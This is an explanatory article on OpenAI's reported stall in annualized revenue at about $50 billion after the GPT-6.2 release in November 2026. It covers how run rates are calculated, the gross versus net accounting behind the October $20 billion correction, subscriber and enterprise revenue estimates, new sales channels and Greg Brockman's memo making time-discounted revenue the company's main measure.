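# OpenAI's stalled revenue growth after the release of GPT-6.2, December 2026

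## What was reported about OpenAI's revenue in December 2026?

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot whose release in 2022 created the mass market for generative AI. Individuals pay for monthly subscriptions. Organizations buy OpenAI's products for their staff, and the money they spend is called enterprise revenue. Developers and companies also pay, usually by volume, to use its models in their own software through an interface called an API. More recently, OpenAI has started selling cybersecurity products and advertising in ChatGPT. Its closest rival is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI employees.

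OpenAI is a private company with no duty to publish accounts, so outsiders learn about its finances from what its executives choose to say and from what people who have seen its documents tell journalists. The company plans an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on a stock exchange, sometime in 2027. It had ruled out a listing in 2026 after a series of safety incidents with its models, according to 郑 (2026), *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*, an October article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

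The press most often reports annualized revenue, or the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It measures the current pace of revenue and is a poor guide to how much money came in over the past twelve months. Almost all of the December news concerns this number.

### The Wall Street Journal's report

The Wall Street Journal reported on the evening of 3 December 2026 that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue goals for the fourth quarter, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to those people, OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. Consumers and businesses had both spent less than OpenAI expected, and a main reason was the weak debut of GPT-6.2, a family of models released on 17 November.

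Most of these claims come from several people. The 20% gap comes from only one, as 박 (2026) explained in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* for the Korean news site iNews24. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, also credits the gap to a single Journal source. Other outlets left out this detail. For example, the Dutch wire story in Nieuws.nl's *OpenAI loopt achter op omzetdoelen door zwakke start GPT-6.2* (2026) attributes the gap to "insiders" in the plural. The two more specific accounts are probably right, since it is easier to omit a distinction like that than to invent one.

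The claim that revenue was flat depends on two measurements, from the end of September and the end of November, and the September one is much better established. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Yahoo Finance on 10 November that the company had ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion in annualized revenue, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported a figure approaching $50 billion, and a person familiar with the matter had separately told Reuters the same thing, in a story KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

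The November figure comes only from the Journal's sources. Dozens of headlines followed on 4 December, but Faisal, Landymore, 박 and the Dutch wire copy all take the number from the Journal, so they don't independently confirm it. OpenAI did not dispute the number in any reply these outlets printed. This is mild evidence that it is correct, though companies often don't dispute leaked figures even when they are wrong.

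Both figures are also rounded, so the run rate may not have been exactly flat. If "close to $50 billion" in September meant $48 billion and "about $50 billion" in November meant $51 billion, it would have grown by 6% in two months, which compounds to more than 40% a year. A small decline would fit the reported figures equally well. But rounding could not conceal growth anywhere near the pace that OpenAI had been reporting or had planned for.

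Revenue booked for the third quarter had risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, cited The Information's report that Friar had said the run rate grew even faster, by 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Dina also cited a Bloomberg story of 9 October, in which people familiar with OpenAI's fundraising talks said the company had told investors to expect annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Most of the increase was expected to come from enterprise sales.

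The October forecast may explain the 20% gap. Accounts of the Journal's story give the gap only as a percentage, with no dollar figure for the internal outlook, but $50 billion is 20% below $62.5 billion. A run rate that grew by a steady percentage each month, from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December, would have reached almost exactly that level at the end of November. So the internal outlook and the forecast to investors may be the same plan at two different dates, though this is a guess from arithmetic. If the outlook of roughly $62 billion was instead a target for the end of December, then OpenAI was either using a lower number internally than the one it had given investors in October, or had cut its plans since. A run rate of $50 billion is about 29% below the $70 billion forecast, with one month left to reach it.

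The second-hand accounts differ slightly on customers' spending. 박 wrote that neither individuals nor businesses had raised their spending as much as the company hoped, so spending may still have risen somewhat. Landymore wrote that customers had not increased their spending at all. None of these accounts divides the shortfall between the two groups, so either ChatGPT subscribers or companies could account for most of it.

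The wording also varies on how much of the blame GPT-6.2 should carry. The Journal's sources said "in large part", in the version that The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) printed. Fortune's version was "at least partially", and Faisal's was "one main cause". The first is a much stronger claim than the second. (The News International's headline is simply wrong, incidentally. OpenAI did not unveil any targets, and the only knowledge of them comes from the leak.)

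### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI declined to comment for the Dutch wire story, which drew on Bloomberg, and did not immediately respond to Reuters. In a statement to the Journal, a spokesman said that the company was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", and that it was opening up "significant new commercial opportunities" in areas like cybersecurity. According to Faisal, OpenAI also told the Journal that it had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and that this was enough to plan for the long term. According to 박, OpenAI added that it was preparing a new group of models for emerging markets such as cybersecurity, and that it would expand ChatGPT advertising, which had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue.

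On the afternoon of 4 December, Fortune published *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which summarized the Journal's report and added some material of its own. OpenAI told the magazine that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter.

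None of this contradicts the Journal. The reported stall began when the third quarter ended on 30 September, so enterprise revenue could have doubled by then and stopped growing in October and November. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 29 September, had already reported that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. "Increasingly diversified" describes the mix of a company's revenue, which can change while the total stays the same. "Rapidly growing" is relevant, but OpenAI attached no figure or period to it. Nor did OpenAI give a run rate for November, which could have rebutted the story.

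Faisal's account of Friar's interview gives a slightly different version of the enterprise claim, that "growth in its enterprise business doubled". That would be a much weaker result. If a business's growth rate rises from 20% to 40%, its growth has doubled but its revenue has risen by less than half. The statement to Forlini is the better guide to what OpenAI means because it came from the company itself and refers to the run rate.

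Forlini also asked how OpenAI calculates its annualized revenue, but the company declined to comment. The term has no standard definition, so a company can extrapolate from a quarter, a month or a single day of revenue, and the choice can change the result by billions of dollars.

A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. This looks like the figure that OpenAI gave the Journal, but without the date. That figure was for the end of September, before two more months of heavy spending. 박 describes the sum as cash, while Forlini and Faisal say only that it is on the balance sheet, so it could include other assets.

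CNBC also cited an anonymous source, who said OpenAI thinks broader trends remain strong but gave no figures.

### Two misreadings

The Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stagnated, which means its growth rate had fallen to somewhere near zero. Fortune's headline instead says that the "revenue growth rate" is stagnating, which literally means that revenue kept growing at a constant rate. If revenue had kept growing at the third-quarter rate of 70% every three months, it would have reached about $71 billion annualized by the end of November. A few lines below the headline, Forlini's article correctly puts the run rate at roughly what it was two months before. Landymore describes the run rate as "declining", which the Journal's figures do not show.

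The $50 billion figure reported in December already applied in September, so it does not mean that OpenAI lost more than a quarter of its revenue in the autumn. Readers may think it does because Mills reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) explained the lower figure in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales through partners the way Anthropic counts its own, so that investors could compare the two companies.

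The source of the $70 billion figure, an estimate of where OpenAI stood in September, is still disputed. Dina collected the competing accounts. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an event, a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI, and a person who spoke to The Information traced it to one investor's estimate. The figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's forecast, because the company also told investors that it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of December.

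### Timeline, September to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Mills reports for Axios that annualized revenue is nearing $70 billion and that enterprise sales have more than doubled since July. |
| 30 September | The third quarter ends. Annualized revenue is close to $50 billion, by Friar's later account. Revenue for the quarter is $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the second quarter, according to The Information. |
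| 8 October | The Financial Times reports the figure of nearly $50 billion. Mills attributes the $20 billion difference to the way companies count sales through partners. |
| 9 October | Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $70 billion or more in annualized revenue by the end of the year, as Dina relates. |
| 10 November | Friar confirms the September run rate in an interview with Yahoo Finance. |
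| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2. |
| 30 November | Annualized revenue is still about $50 billion, according to the Journal's sources. |
| 3 December | The Wall Street Journal reports the stall and the gap of nearly 20% to the internal outlook. |
| 4 December | Forlini publishes OpenAI's further reply in Fortune. Shares in several AI-related companies fall. |

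## What does $50 billion of annualized revenue mean?

The $50 billion is OpenAI's sales pace at the end of November, expressed as a yearly amount. If sales stay at that pace through December, its revenue for calendar year 2026 will be about $35 billion. The total is lower because OpenAI's run rate was only $20 billion in January, according to the Reuters story that KSL carried.

### How OpenAI calculates its run rate

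The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Landymore, gives the fullest description of the method. OpenAI combines its revenue from active subscriptions in a given period, such as a month or a quarter, with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. It bases the projection on recent usage.

The subscription part is fairly predictable. Someone who pays $20 this month will probably pay again next month, so multiplying by twelve is wrong only to the extent that people cancel or join. Usage is harder to project. A company that pays for the API by volume can triple its spending in a week, or switch its software to a competitor's model and pay OpenAI nothing. The projection assumes that it will do neither. "Annual recurring revenue", the term in Mills's September headline, doesn't quite suit OpenAI, because revenue from usage recurs only if customers keep using the product as much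 as before.

Annualized revenue can depend heavily on the period used to calculate it. Suppose a company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $240 million a year. Its API customers spent $30 million in the past month, including $1.5 million on the last day. Multiplying the month by 12 gives $360 million of usage and a total run rate of $600 million. Multiplying the day by 365 gives $548 million of usage and a total of $788 million, which is 31% higher. The company could report either total without lying, since the last day may have been the start of a boom or just an unusually busy day.

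OpenAI wouldn't explain its method to Forlini, so the period it uses isn't public. Companies often multiply one month's revenue by 12, according to the Reuters story. OpenAI's own third-quarter figures rule out at least one option. The 70% growth that Friar reported for the quarter puts the run rate at about $29 billion at the end of June. If it then rose in a straight line to $50 billion, the different periods would have given these results on 30 September:

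| Period | Revenue in the period | Multiplied by | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September | $9.9 billion | 4 | $40 billion |
| September | $3.9 billion | 12 | $47 billion |
| 30 September | $137 million | 365 | $50 billion |

OpenAI gave a figure close to $50 billion, so it can't have multiplied the quarter's revenue by four. It could have annualized September's revenue, since "close to" is imprecise and growth may have been fastest at the end of the quarter, or it could have used a shorter period.

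Once revenue stops growing, every period gives nearly the same annualized figure, so the choice of period matters less for November. It still matters a little because the last week of the month included Thanksgiving, when most American offices close and businesses probably use the API less, and the last day was Cyber Monday, when online shops advertise heavily. Friar said at an industry event in early December that advertising in ChatGPT had been running at $2 billion a year before the holiday period and was at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An extra $1 billion a year is only $2.7 million a day, so a few days of holiday shopping could produce it. But $1 billion is only 2% of OpenAI's total run rate, and effects of that size can't account for a shortfall of nearly 20%.

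### What OpenAI booked in the third quarter

Recognized revenue is what a company has booked for a past period under accounting rules, so it involves no projection of future sales. Mills expects investors to prefer recognized revenue once AI companies are publicly traded, and thinks run rates are better suited to early-stage startups.

OpenAI had never booked as much as $10 billion in a quarter before the third quarter of 2026, and the sum was almost three times the figure for a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The number first came from an unnamed person, but Friar has since given it publicly, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews that drew on the Journal. (The company's adjusted losses also widened in the quarter, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue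 hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported.)

Friar's other statements fit the total well. She said that enterprise business had doubled from the previous quarter, that consumer sales had risen by 20%, and that each now made up half of revenue. If each half was $5 billion, enterprise had grown from about $2.5 billion and consumer from about $4.2 billion. Those add up to $6.7 billion, the figure Reuters had reported a month earlier for the second quarter.

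The quarter's $10 billion in revenue is consistent with an annualized rate of $50 billion at the end of the quarter. Multiplying $10 billion by four gives $40 billion, which is the average annualized rate over the quarter. A rate that climbs steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion averages about $40 billion.

If the run rate stays at $50 billion from October to December, OpenAI will book a quarter of that, or $12.5 billion, for the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. OpenAI could therefore truthfully announce strong quarterly growth early next year, even though its sales were flat from October to December. The increase would come from customers and spending that it gained between July and September, which counted for only part of the third quarter but will count for all of the fourth.

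Quarterly revenue is slow to show a stall. If the run rate fell steadily from $50 billion to $30 billion over the fourth quarter, OpenAI would still book $10 billion for the quarter. If the run rate instead stays at $50 billion, quarterly growth won't fall to zero until the first quarter of 2027, when OpenAI would book another $12.5 billion.

The estimate of $35 billion for the whole of 2026 comes from adding up the quarters. Revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter. According to 杨, that was 18% more than in the first, so first-quarter revenue must have been about $5.7 billion. Adding $10 billion for the third quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth makes $34.9 billion. Only the fourth-quarter number depends on the leaked November figure. If OpenAI had met its plans for that quarter, the total would have been a couple of billion dollars higher.

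### One sale, two revenue figures

Run rates also depend on how a company counts sales through partners. Many businesses buy AI models from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, which hosts the model, bills the customer and keeps a cut. Under gross reporting, the AI company records the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, it records only the share it keeps.

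Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, an example that Mills takes from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of such sales, according to an analysis by Reuters. With a cut of that size, the two methods give these results:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $84 |
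| Provider's cut, recorded as an expense | $16 | none |
| Left for the AI company | $84 | $84 |

The AI company ends up with the same $84 either way, but the gross method shows 19% more revenue. Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI uses the net method for at least some of its partner sales. Mills wrote that both comply with American accounting standards because the right choice depends on the contract. McKenna told Mills that the deciding factors are who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

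This makes Anthropic look larger next to OpenAI than it would if both used one method. The size of the distortion depends on how much a company sells through partners. Such sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year, according to Reuters, so the partners' cut came to about 8% of the total. If those proportions still held in July, Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion that month would have been about $60 billion on a net basis. The difference would not change which company was ahead.

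The two methods also react differently when customers change how they buy. If a customer who paid OpenAI $100 directly moves to a cloud provider that keeps $16, OpenAI's net revenue falls to $84, even if the customer's usage doesn't change. Friar has said that OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, held it back from selling through other clouds, and that she expects such sales to be a powerful driver in 2027. A shift to partners probably doesn't explain the flat run rate, though. Even if a fifth of OpenAI's revenue had moved to cloud providers within two months, at a cut of 16%, the run rate would have dropped by only about 3%.

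### The October correction

The difference between gross and net became news in October, when OpenAI's reported revenue seemed to drop by $20 billion overnight. The confusion had started in August. Bloomberg and The Information reported that the run rate had passed $40 billion by the middle of the month, as Dina recounts. A person with knowledge of the figure later told The Information that it included money OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to Azure customers. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April, when the two companies changed their agreement, so the August figure overstated its current business.

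On 29 September, Mills reported annualized revenue of almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the quarter. Other outlets repeated this until 8 October, when the Financial Times, Axios and Reuters all gave the lower figure and the Nasdaq index closed down 1.25% (Euronews, *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?*, 2026).

Mills's sources called the higher figure an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who gave a similar account and put the gross figure at $68 billion. The source also said the run rate had grown by 77% in the third quarter, slightly more than Friar's 70%. The correction changed the reported size of the business but had little effect on its reported third-quarter growth.

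Reports disagree about who made the adjustment. The Financial Times agreed with the sources of CNN and The Information that it came from outside the company, and blamed "attempts by OpenAI's own investors" to compare the two businesses. Only Reuters traced the figure to OpenAI itself, while Mills left the question open. OpenAI was raising money at the time, so people close to the company had an obvious interest in saying that it hadn't given investors two figures $20 billion apart, though they may still have been right.

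According to The Information, the investor's estimate followed a statement by Friar that the run rate had grown by 70% since June. This may reconcile the accounts. If Friar gave a growth rate at an event and someone in the audience converted it into a dollar figure, they could easily have passed that figure on as what OpenAI had "indicated".

The $20 billion difference is also too large for the official explanation. If partners kept 16% of each sale, as they do with Anthropic, adding back their cut would raise OpenAI's revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion only if customers bought $125 billion a year through partners, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue on any count. So the adjustment must have involved something other than cuts of that size.

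The $50 billion figure may have included Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models on Azure at their full price. If OpenAI no longer receives money from those sales, its net revenue would exclude them entirely, and $20 billion of them a year would be enough to explain the difference. The Reuters story gives this some support, since it describes OpenAI as leaving out sales through cloud partners altogether, whereas Mills describes it as recording its share. But the figure would then not be comparable with Anthropic's, because it would include sales from which OpenAI kept nothing, while Anthropic keeps most of the money from its partner sales.

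The other possibility is that the $68 billion was a mistake. The last widely reported run rate before September was $40 billion, and $40 billion plus 70% is exactly $68 billion. An investor who heard Friar's growth rate might have applied it to that number. This would be wrong, because the $40 billion was a figure for mid-August and the 70% was measured from the end of June. The result would also have included the old Azure revenue, which might be how "partner sales" came into the explanation. This is a guess, and the sources who described a deliberate gross-up may well be right, but it fits the numbers without requiring $125 billion of partner sales.

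The $70 billion figure doesn't match the accounts. If OpenAI's net run rate had grown by 70% to reach $70 billion, it would have averaged about $56 billion over the quarter, and OpenAI would have booked about $14 billion instead of the $10 billion it did book. Friar's November disclosure is therefore good evidence for the corrected figure, and it doesn't rely on the anonymous sources from October.

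OpenAI did not dispute the $70 billion figure while it was circulating, according to The Information, even though it was $20 billion above what the company was telling investors. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that a figure is accurate. Its silence in December about the November figure is somewhat better evidence, because a company has more reason to correct a number that makes it look bad.

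### How far is OpenAI below its plans?

The internal outlook of roughly $62.5 billion could be anywhere from about $60 billion to $64 billion, because the 20% gap and the run rate are both rounded. Even $64 billion is below the $70 billion or more that OpenAI told investors to expect by the end of the year.

The simplest explanation is still that the two figures belong to different dates in one plan. However, the reports describe a forecast for the quarter and don't mention November. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a Guardian article that uses the same wording.

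If the outlook was an average for the whole quarter, and revenue was expected to rise in a straight line from $50 billion to $70 billion, the outlook would have been about $60 billion. The November run rate is 17% below that, which is still close to "nearly 20%", though a slightly worse fit. If the gap was instead measured against an internal forecast that OpenAI had lowered since October, it understates how far the company has fallen behind the plan it showed investors.

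A difference between gross and net revenue is a less likely explanation. For $62.5 billion of net revenue to become $70 billion gross, partners would have to keep about 11% of all customer spending. If their cut is 16%, two-thirds of all sales would have to go through them, which is hard to reconcile with Friar's description of cloud distribution as a driver for 2027. The $70 billion forecast also makes little sense as a gross figure if the September number was real, because OpenAI would have been telling investors to expect almost no growth for the rest of the year.

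None of the reports settles which explanation is right. That would require someone to reveal the date the internal outlook referred to and whether OpenAI had changed it.

The shortfall in booked revenue is much smaller than the $20 billion gap in run rates. If annualized revenue had risen steadily from $50 billion to $70 billion during the fourth quarter, OpenAI would have booked about $15 billion. With a flat run rate it will book $12.5 billion, about $2.5 billion less. The shortfall would be larger next year, because OpenAI would enter 2027 with annualized revenue $20 billion below the forecast it gave investors.

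OpenAI is very unlikely to reach $70 billion in time. It would need to grow by 40% from $50 billion in December alone, and it averaged about 19% a month in the third quarter. The forecast already assumed a slowdown, from 70% growth in the third quarter to 40% over the next three months. The only quick way to reach $70 billion would be to count revenue differently. If OpenAI announces a figure like that in January, it would be worth checking whether it includes partners' sales at full price.

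## Where does OpenAI's revenue come from?

Friar said in her November interview that organizations and individuals each bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue. Six days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference in California that the enterprise share was already more than half, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, he called it "the bulk", which sounds like well over half.

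Both executives can be right if Friar was describing the third quarter as a whole and Brockman was describing the end of it. Annualized consumer revenue averaged about $17 billion in the second quarter and $20 billion in the third. On that trend it would have reached about $22 billion by the end of September, which leaves $28 billion, or 56% of the run rate, for enterprise. This rough estimate implies that the enterprise run rate grew about two and a half times during the quarter, somewhat more than the doubling OpenAI reports, so the true enterprise figure may be a few billion dollars lower.

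OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown within the consumer and enterprise halves, so outsiders don't know how enterprise revenue divides among ChatGPT accounts for employees (known as seats), API sales and Codex, its coding agent. Advertising, at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, presumably belongs to the consumer half.

According to 财联社's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), Friar attributed third-quarter enterprise growth to coding products, cybersecurity products and the business rollout of Dots, OpenAI's always-on AI agents. Sales to small and medium-sized businesses also grew faster than in any of the previous six quarters. But this growth followed a weak first half of the year, which Brockman called hard. 吕 adds that OpenAI trailed Anthropic among business customers and that Codex attracted limited attention. OpenAI's position improved in the third quarter with products such as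 the model GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work.

### Fixed fees and metered use

OpenAI's main sources of revenue grow in different ways:

| Source | How customers pay | What makes revenue grow |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | A fixed monthly fee | More subscribers, upgrades, higher prices |
| Business seats | Usually a fixed fee per employee | More companies, more employees with access |
| API and other metered products | By volume | Heavier use, bigger tasks, more customers |
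| Advertising in ChatGPT | Advertisers pay | More ads, higher ad prices |

Someone on ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, can use the chatbot far more than last year without paying more. As 袁心玥 (2026) points out in *OpenAI被困在增长里*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the extra use may only raise OpenAI's costs. If a subscriber's questions cost $5 a month to answer and usage triples, the cost rises to $15, and OpenAI keeps $5 of the fee instead of $15. Revenue stays at $20. Heavier users are probably less likely to cancel, and some will upgrade, but these effects on revenue are slow and indirect.

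Only subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and some business customers could use OpenAI's Dots agents until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to more paying users, according to 东方财富网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). These users include Plus subscribers. An agent that works all day can use far more computing power than a person typing questions. Unless OpenAI limits that use tightly, it will have to win new subscribers or persuade existing ones to upgrade to cover the cost.

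A business that pays by volume can increase its spending many times over without hiring anyone. OpenAI's own staff are an extreme example. 袁心玥 writes that in October, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at API list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI earns nothing from this internal use, but an outside company that used the models as heavily would pay as much per employee each day as a Plus subscriber pays in ten years. Anthropic's prospectus gives a less extreme example among paying customers, where the top 5% of corporate users of its coding tool spend about 20 times as much as corporate users who don't use the tool.

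### What do 100 million subscribers bring in?

OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Multiplying that number by a few plausible average prices gives a rough idea of how much of the $50 billion comes from subscriptions:

| Average monthly payment | Revenue per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $12 billion | 24% |
| $15 | $18 billion | 36% |
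| $20 | $24 billion | 48% |
| $25 | $30 billion | 60% |

Subscriptions probably don't account for the whole run rate. For that, subscribers would have to pay almost $42 a month on average, and the standard plan costs $20.

ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers include business subscriptions, but OpenAI hasn't said how many, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The more than 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February were all consumers, so comparing the two figures wrongly suggests that the total doubled. OpenAI separately reported more than 9 million paying business users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Counting both groups, the paying base grew by about 70%, from about 59 million to 100 million.

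The number of subscribers is still growing about 20% a quarter, as fast as consumer revenue grew in the third quarter. So the average subscriber is probably paying about as much as before, and most of the growth in consumer revenue comes from new subscribers.

The $22 billion estimate for consumer revenue also fits the estimate of 100 million subscribers reasonably well. Subtracting about $2 billion of advertising leaves $20 billion from subscriptions. If between 9 million and 30 million of the 100 million are business seats, the remaining subscribers pay an average of $18 to $24 a month, close to the price of Plus.

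If the 100 million subscriptions and seats bring in an average of $20 to $25 a month each, they generate $24 billion to $30 billion a year. Subtracting that and advertising from OpenAI's revenue leaves roughly $17 billion to $23 billion, or between a third and a half of the total. Most of this is presumably metered use by businesses and developers, which can grow or disappear faster than the rest of OpenAI's revenue.

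Subscriptions can't easily make up for a shortfall there. Each additional million people on the $20-a-month plan adds $240 million a year, about 0.5% of the $50 billion run rate. To reach $70 billion this way, OpenAI would need another 83 million subscribers.

The December announcement also isn't good evidence that subscriptions have kept growing since the autumn. OpenAI reported more than 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion weekly users, the same round numbers Friar had given three weeks earlier, on 10 November. These figures are too imprecise to tell whether OpenAI gained a few million subscribers in between.

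### What happened after enterprise revenue doubled?

Enterprise sales provided about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth in the third quarter: $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. If the total then stayed flat for two months, enterprise growth must have slowed drastically or consumer revenue must have collapsed. The table starts from the estimated $28 billion and $22 billion at the end of September and shows what each change in enterprise revenue would require of consumer revenue:

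| Enterprise change in two months | Enterprise run rate | Consumer run rate needed | Consumer change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +59% (doubling every three months) | $44 billion | $6 billion | −75% |
| +20% | $34 billion | $16 billion | −25% |
| +10% | $31 billion | $19 billion | −13% |
| None | $28 billion | $22 billion | None |
| −10% | $25 billion | $25 billion | +13% |

The first two rows are very hard to reconcile with a subscriber count above 100 million in both November and December. Even the third row would require about one in eight subscribers to leave, or many to move to cheaper plans. In the last row, consumer revenue keeps growing at its third-quarter pace, so enterprise revenue has to fall by 10%.

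The most likely explanation for the stall is that enterprise revenue barely grew in October and November, and it may have fallen slightly. This is consistent with what The Wall Street Journal's sources said, which was that consumers and businesses both spent less than OpenAI expected. But enterprise sales probably account for most of the shortfall against the internal outlook, because OpenAI had told investors that they would provide most of the growth. The shortfall of about $12.5 billion is also more than half of the estimated consumer run rate, which is too much to explain by subscriptions coming in modestly below expectations.

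Enterprise revenue could double in one quarter and stall in the next because so much of it seems to depend on how much customers use the models. Companies often buy seats a year at a time, so revenue from seats rarely disappears within weeks. But API customers can try a new model on a large scale in September and cut back in October.

### New sales channels

OpenAI made four notable moves in enterprise sales between 9 November and 2 December, all of which 袁心玥 describes:

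| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| 9 November | ChatGPT Enterprise goes on sale in the AWS Marketplace, the software store of Amazon's cloud business. |
| 1 December | OpenAI and AWS expand their partnership. They will jointly send engineers to help companies put AI systems into use. |
| 2 December | The business software company Salesforce agrees to give all its developers and knowledge workers access to ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. |
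| 2 December | OpenAI reverses a decision to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor. |

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder turned critic, now owns Cursor, which has been renamed Grok Build. The tool will offer all the GPT-6 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI will be paid for the use of its models, but Grok Build competes with its own product, Codex. The arrangement makes sense for OpenAI if developers would otherwise have used Anthropic's models in Grok Build, but OpenAI may be worse off if they would have switched to Codex.

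Through the Amazon deals, companies can buy ChatGPT from a supplier they already use, and on-site engineers can help them move from a small trial to daily use, which increases metered revenue. Friar said Anthropic's success had shown her how much potential selling through other companies' clouds had. Azure will remain OpenAI's main cloud partner, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026).

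These four moves could not have raised the November run rate much. Three came after the month had ended, and ChatGPT Enterprise had been in Amazon's store for only three weeks. The Salesforce deal is also small relative to OpenAI's revenue. Even 100,000 added seats at $50 a month would bring in $60 million a year, about 0.1% of the run rate. Heavy use of Codex could make the deal worth several times that, but OpenAI would need many such customers to add $20 billion.

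袁心玥 sees the deals as a response to weak consumer growth and Anthropic's widening lead among businesses. This may describe the strategy correctly, but it explains the timing less convincingly, because agreements between large companies usually take months to negotiate and these talks probably began before anyone knew that revenue would stall.

### The Brockman memo

On 3 December, the day the Journal published its report, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the number of users would no longer be the company's most important measure of success. "Time-discounted revenue" would replace it as the company's "north star", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg saw the memo and reported on it the next day.

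Time-discounted revenue is the present value of the revenue a company expects to receive. A dollar is worth less the later it arrives. With an annual discount rate *r*, revenue *R* arriving in *t* years is worth *R* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. A project's value is the sum of these amounts.

Which projects are worth more depends on the discount rate. Suppose one project will bring in $60 million in six months and another will bring in $100 million in two years. At a rate of 10%, the first is worth $57 million today and the second $83 million. At 50%, the first is worth $49 million and the second $44 million, so the faster project becomes the better choice. No published account of the memo gives OpenAI's rate, but Brockman's other instructions suggest a high one. He told staff that most projects should aim for a horizon of about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

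Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pays for a subscription. The other 1.1 billion cost money to serve and bring in revenue only through advertising or if they subscribe later. Brockman called weekly users and similar numbers "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". OpenAI still intends to increase its weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

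In the memo, OpenAI also plans to continue long-term investments such as using AI to develop drugs, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). Its most sustained investment will be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier, which Brockman expects to be the most important basis for revenue over the next two years.

Brockman presented the change as preparation for the IPO, when OpenAI's business figures will come under more scrutiny. None of the published accounts report that the memo mentioned the stall. But OpenAI's leaders must have had a good idea of the November numbers by then, and those numbers probably influenced a memo about raising revenue soon.

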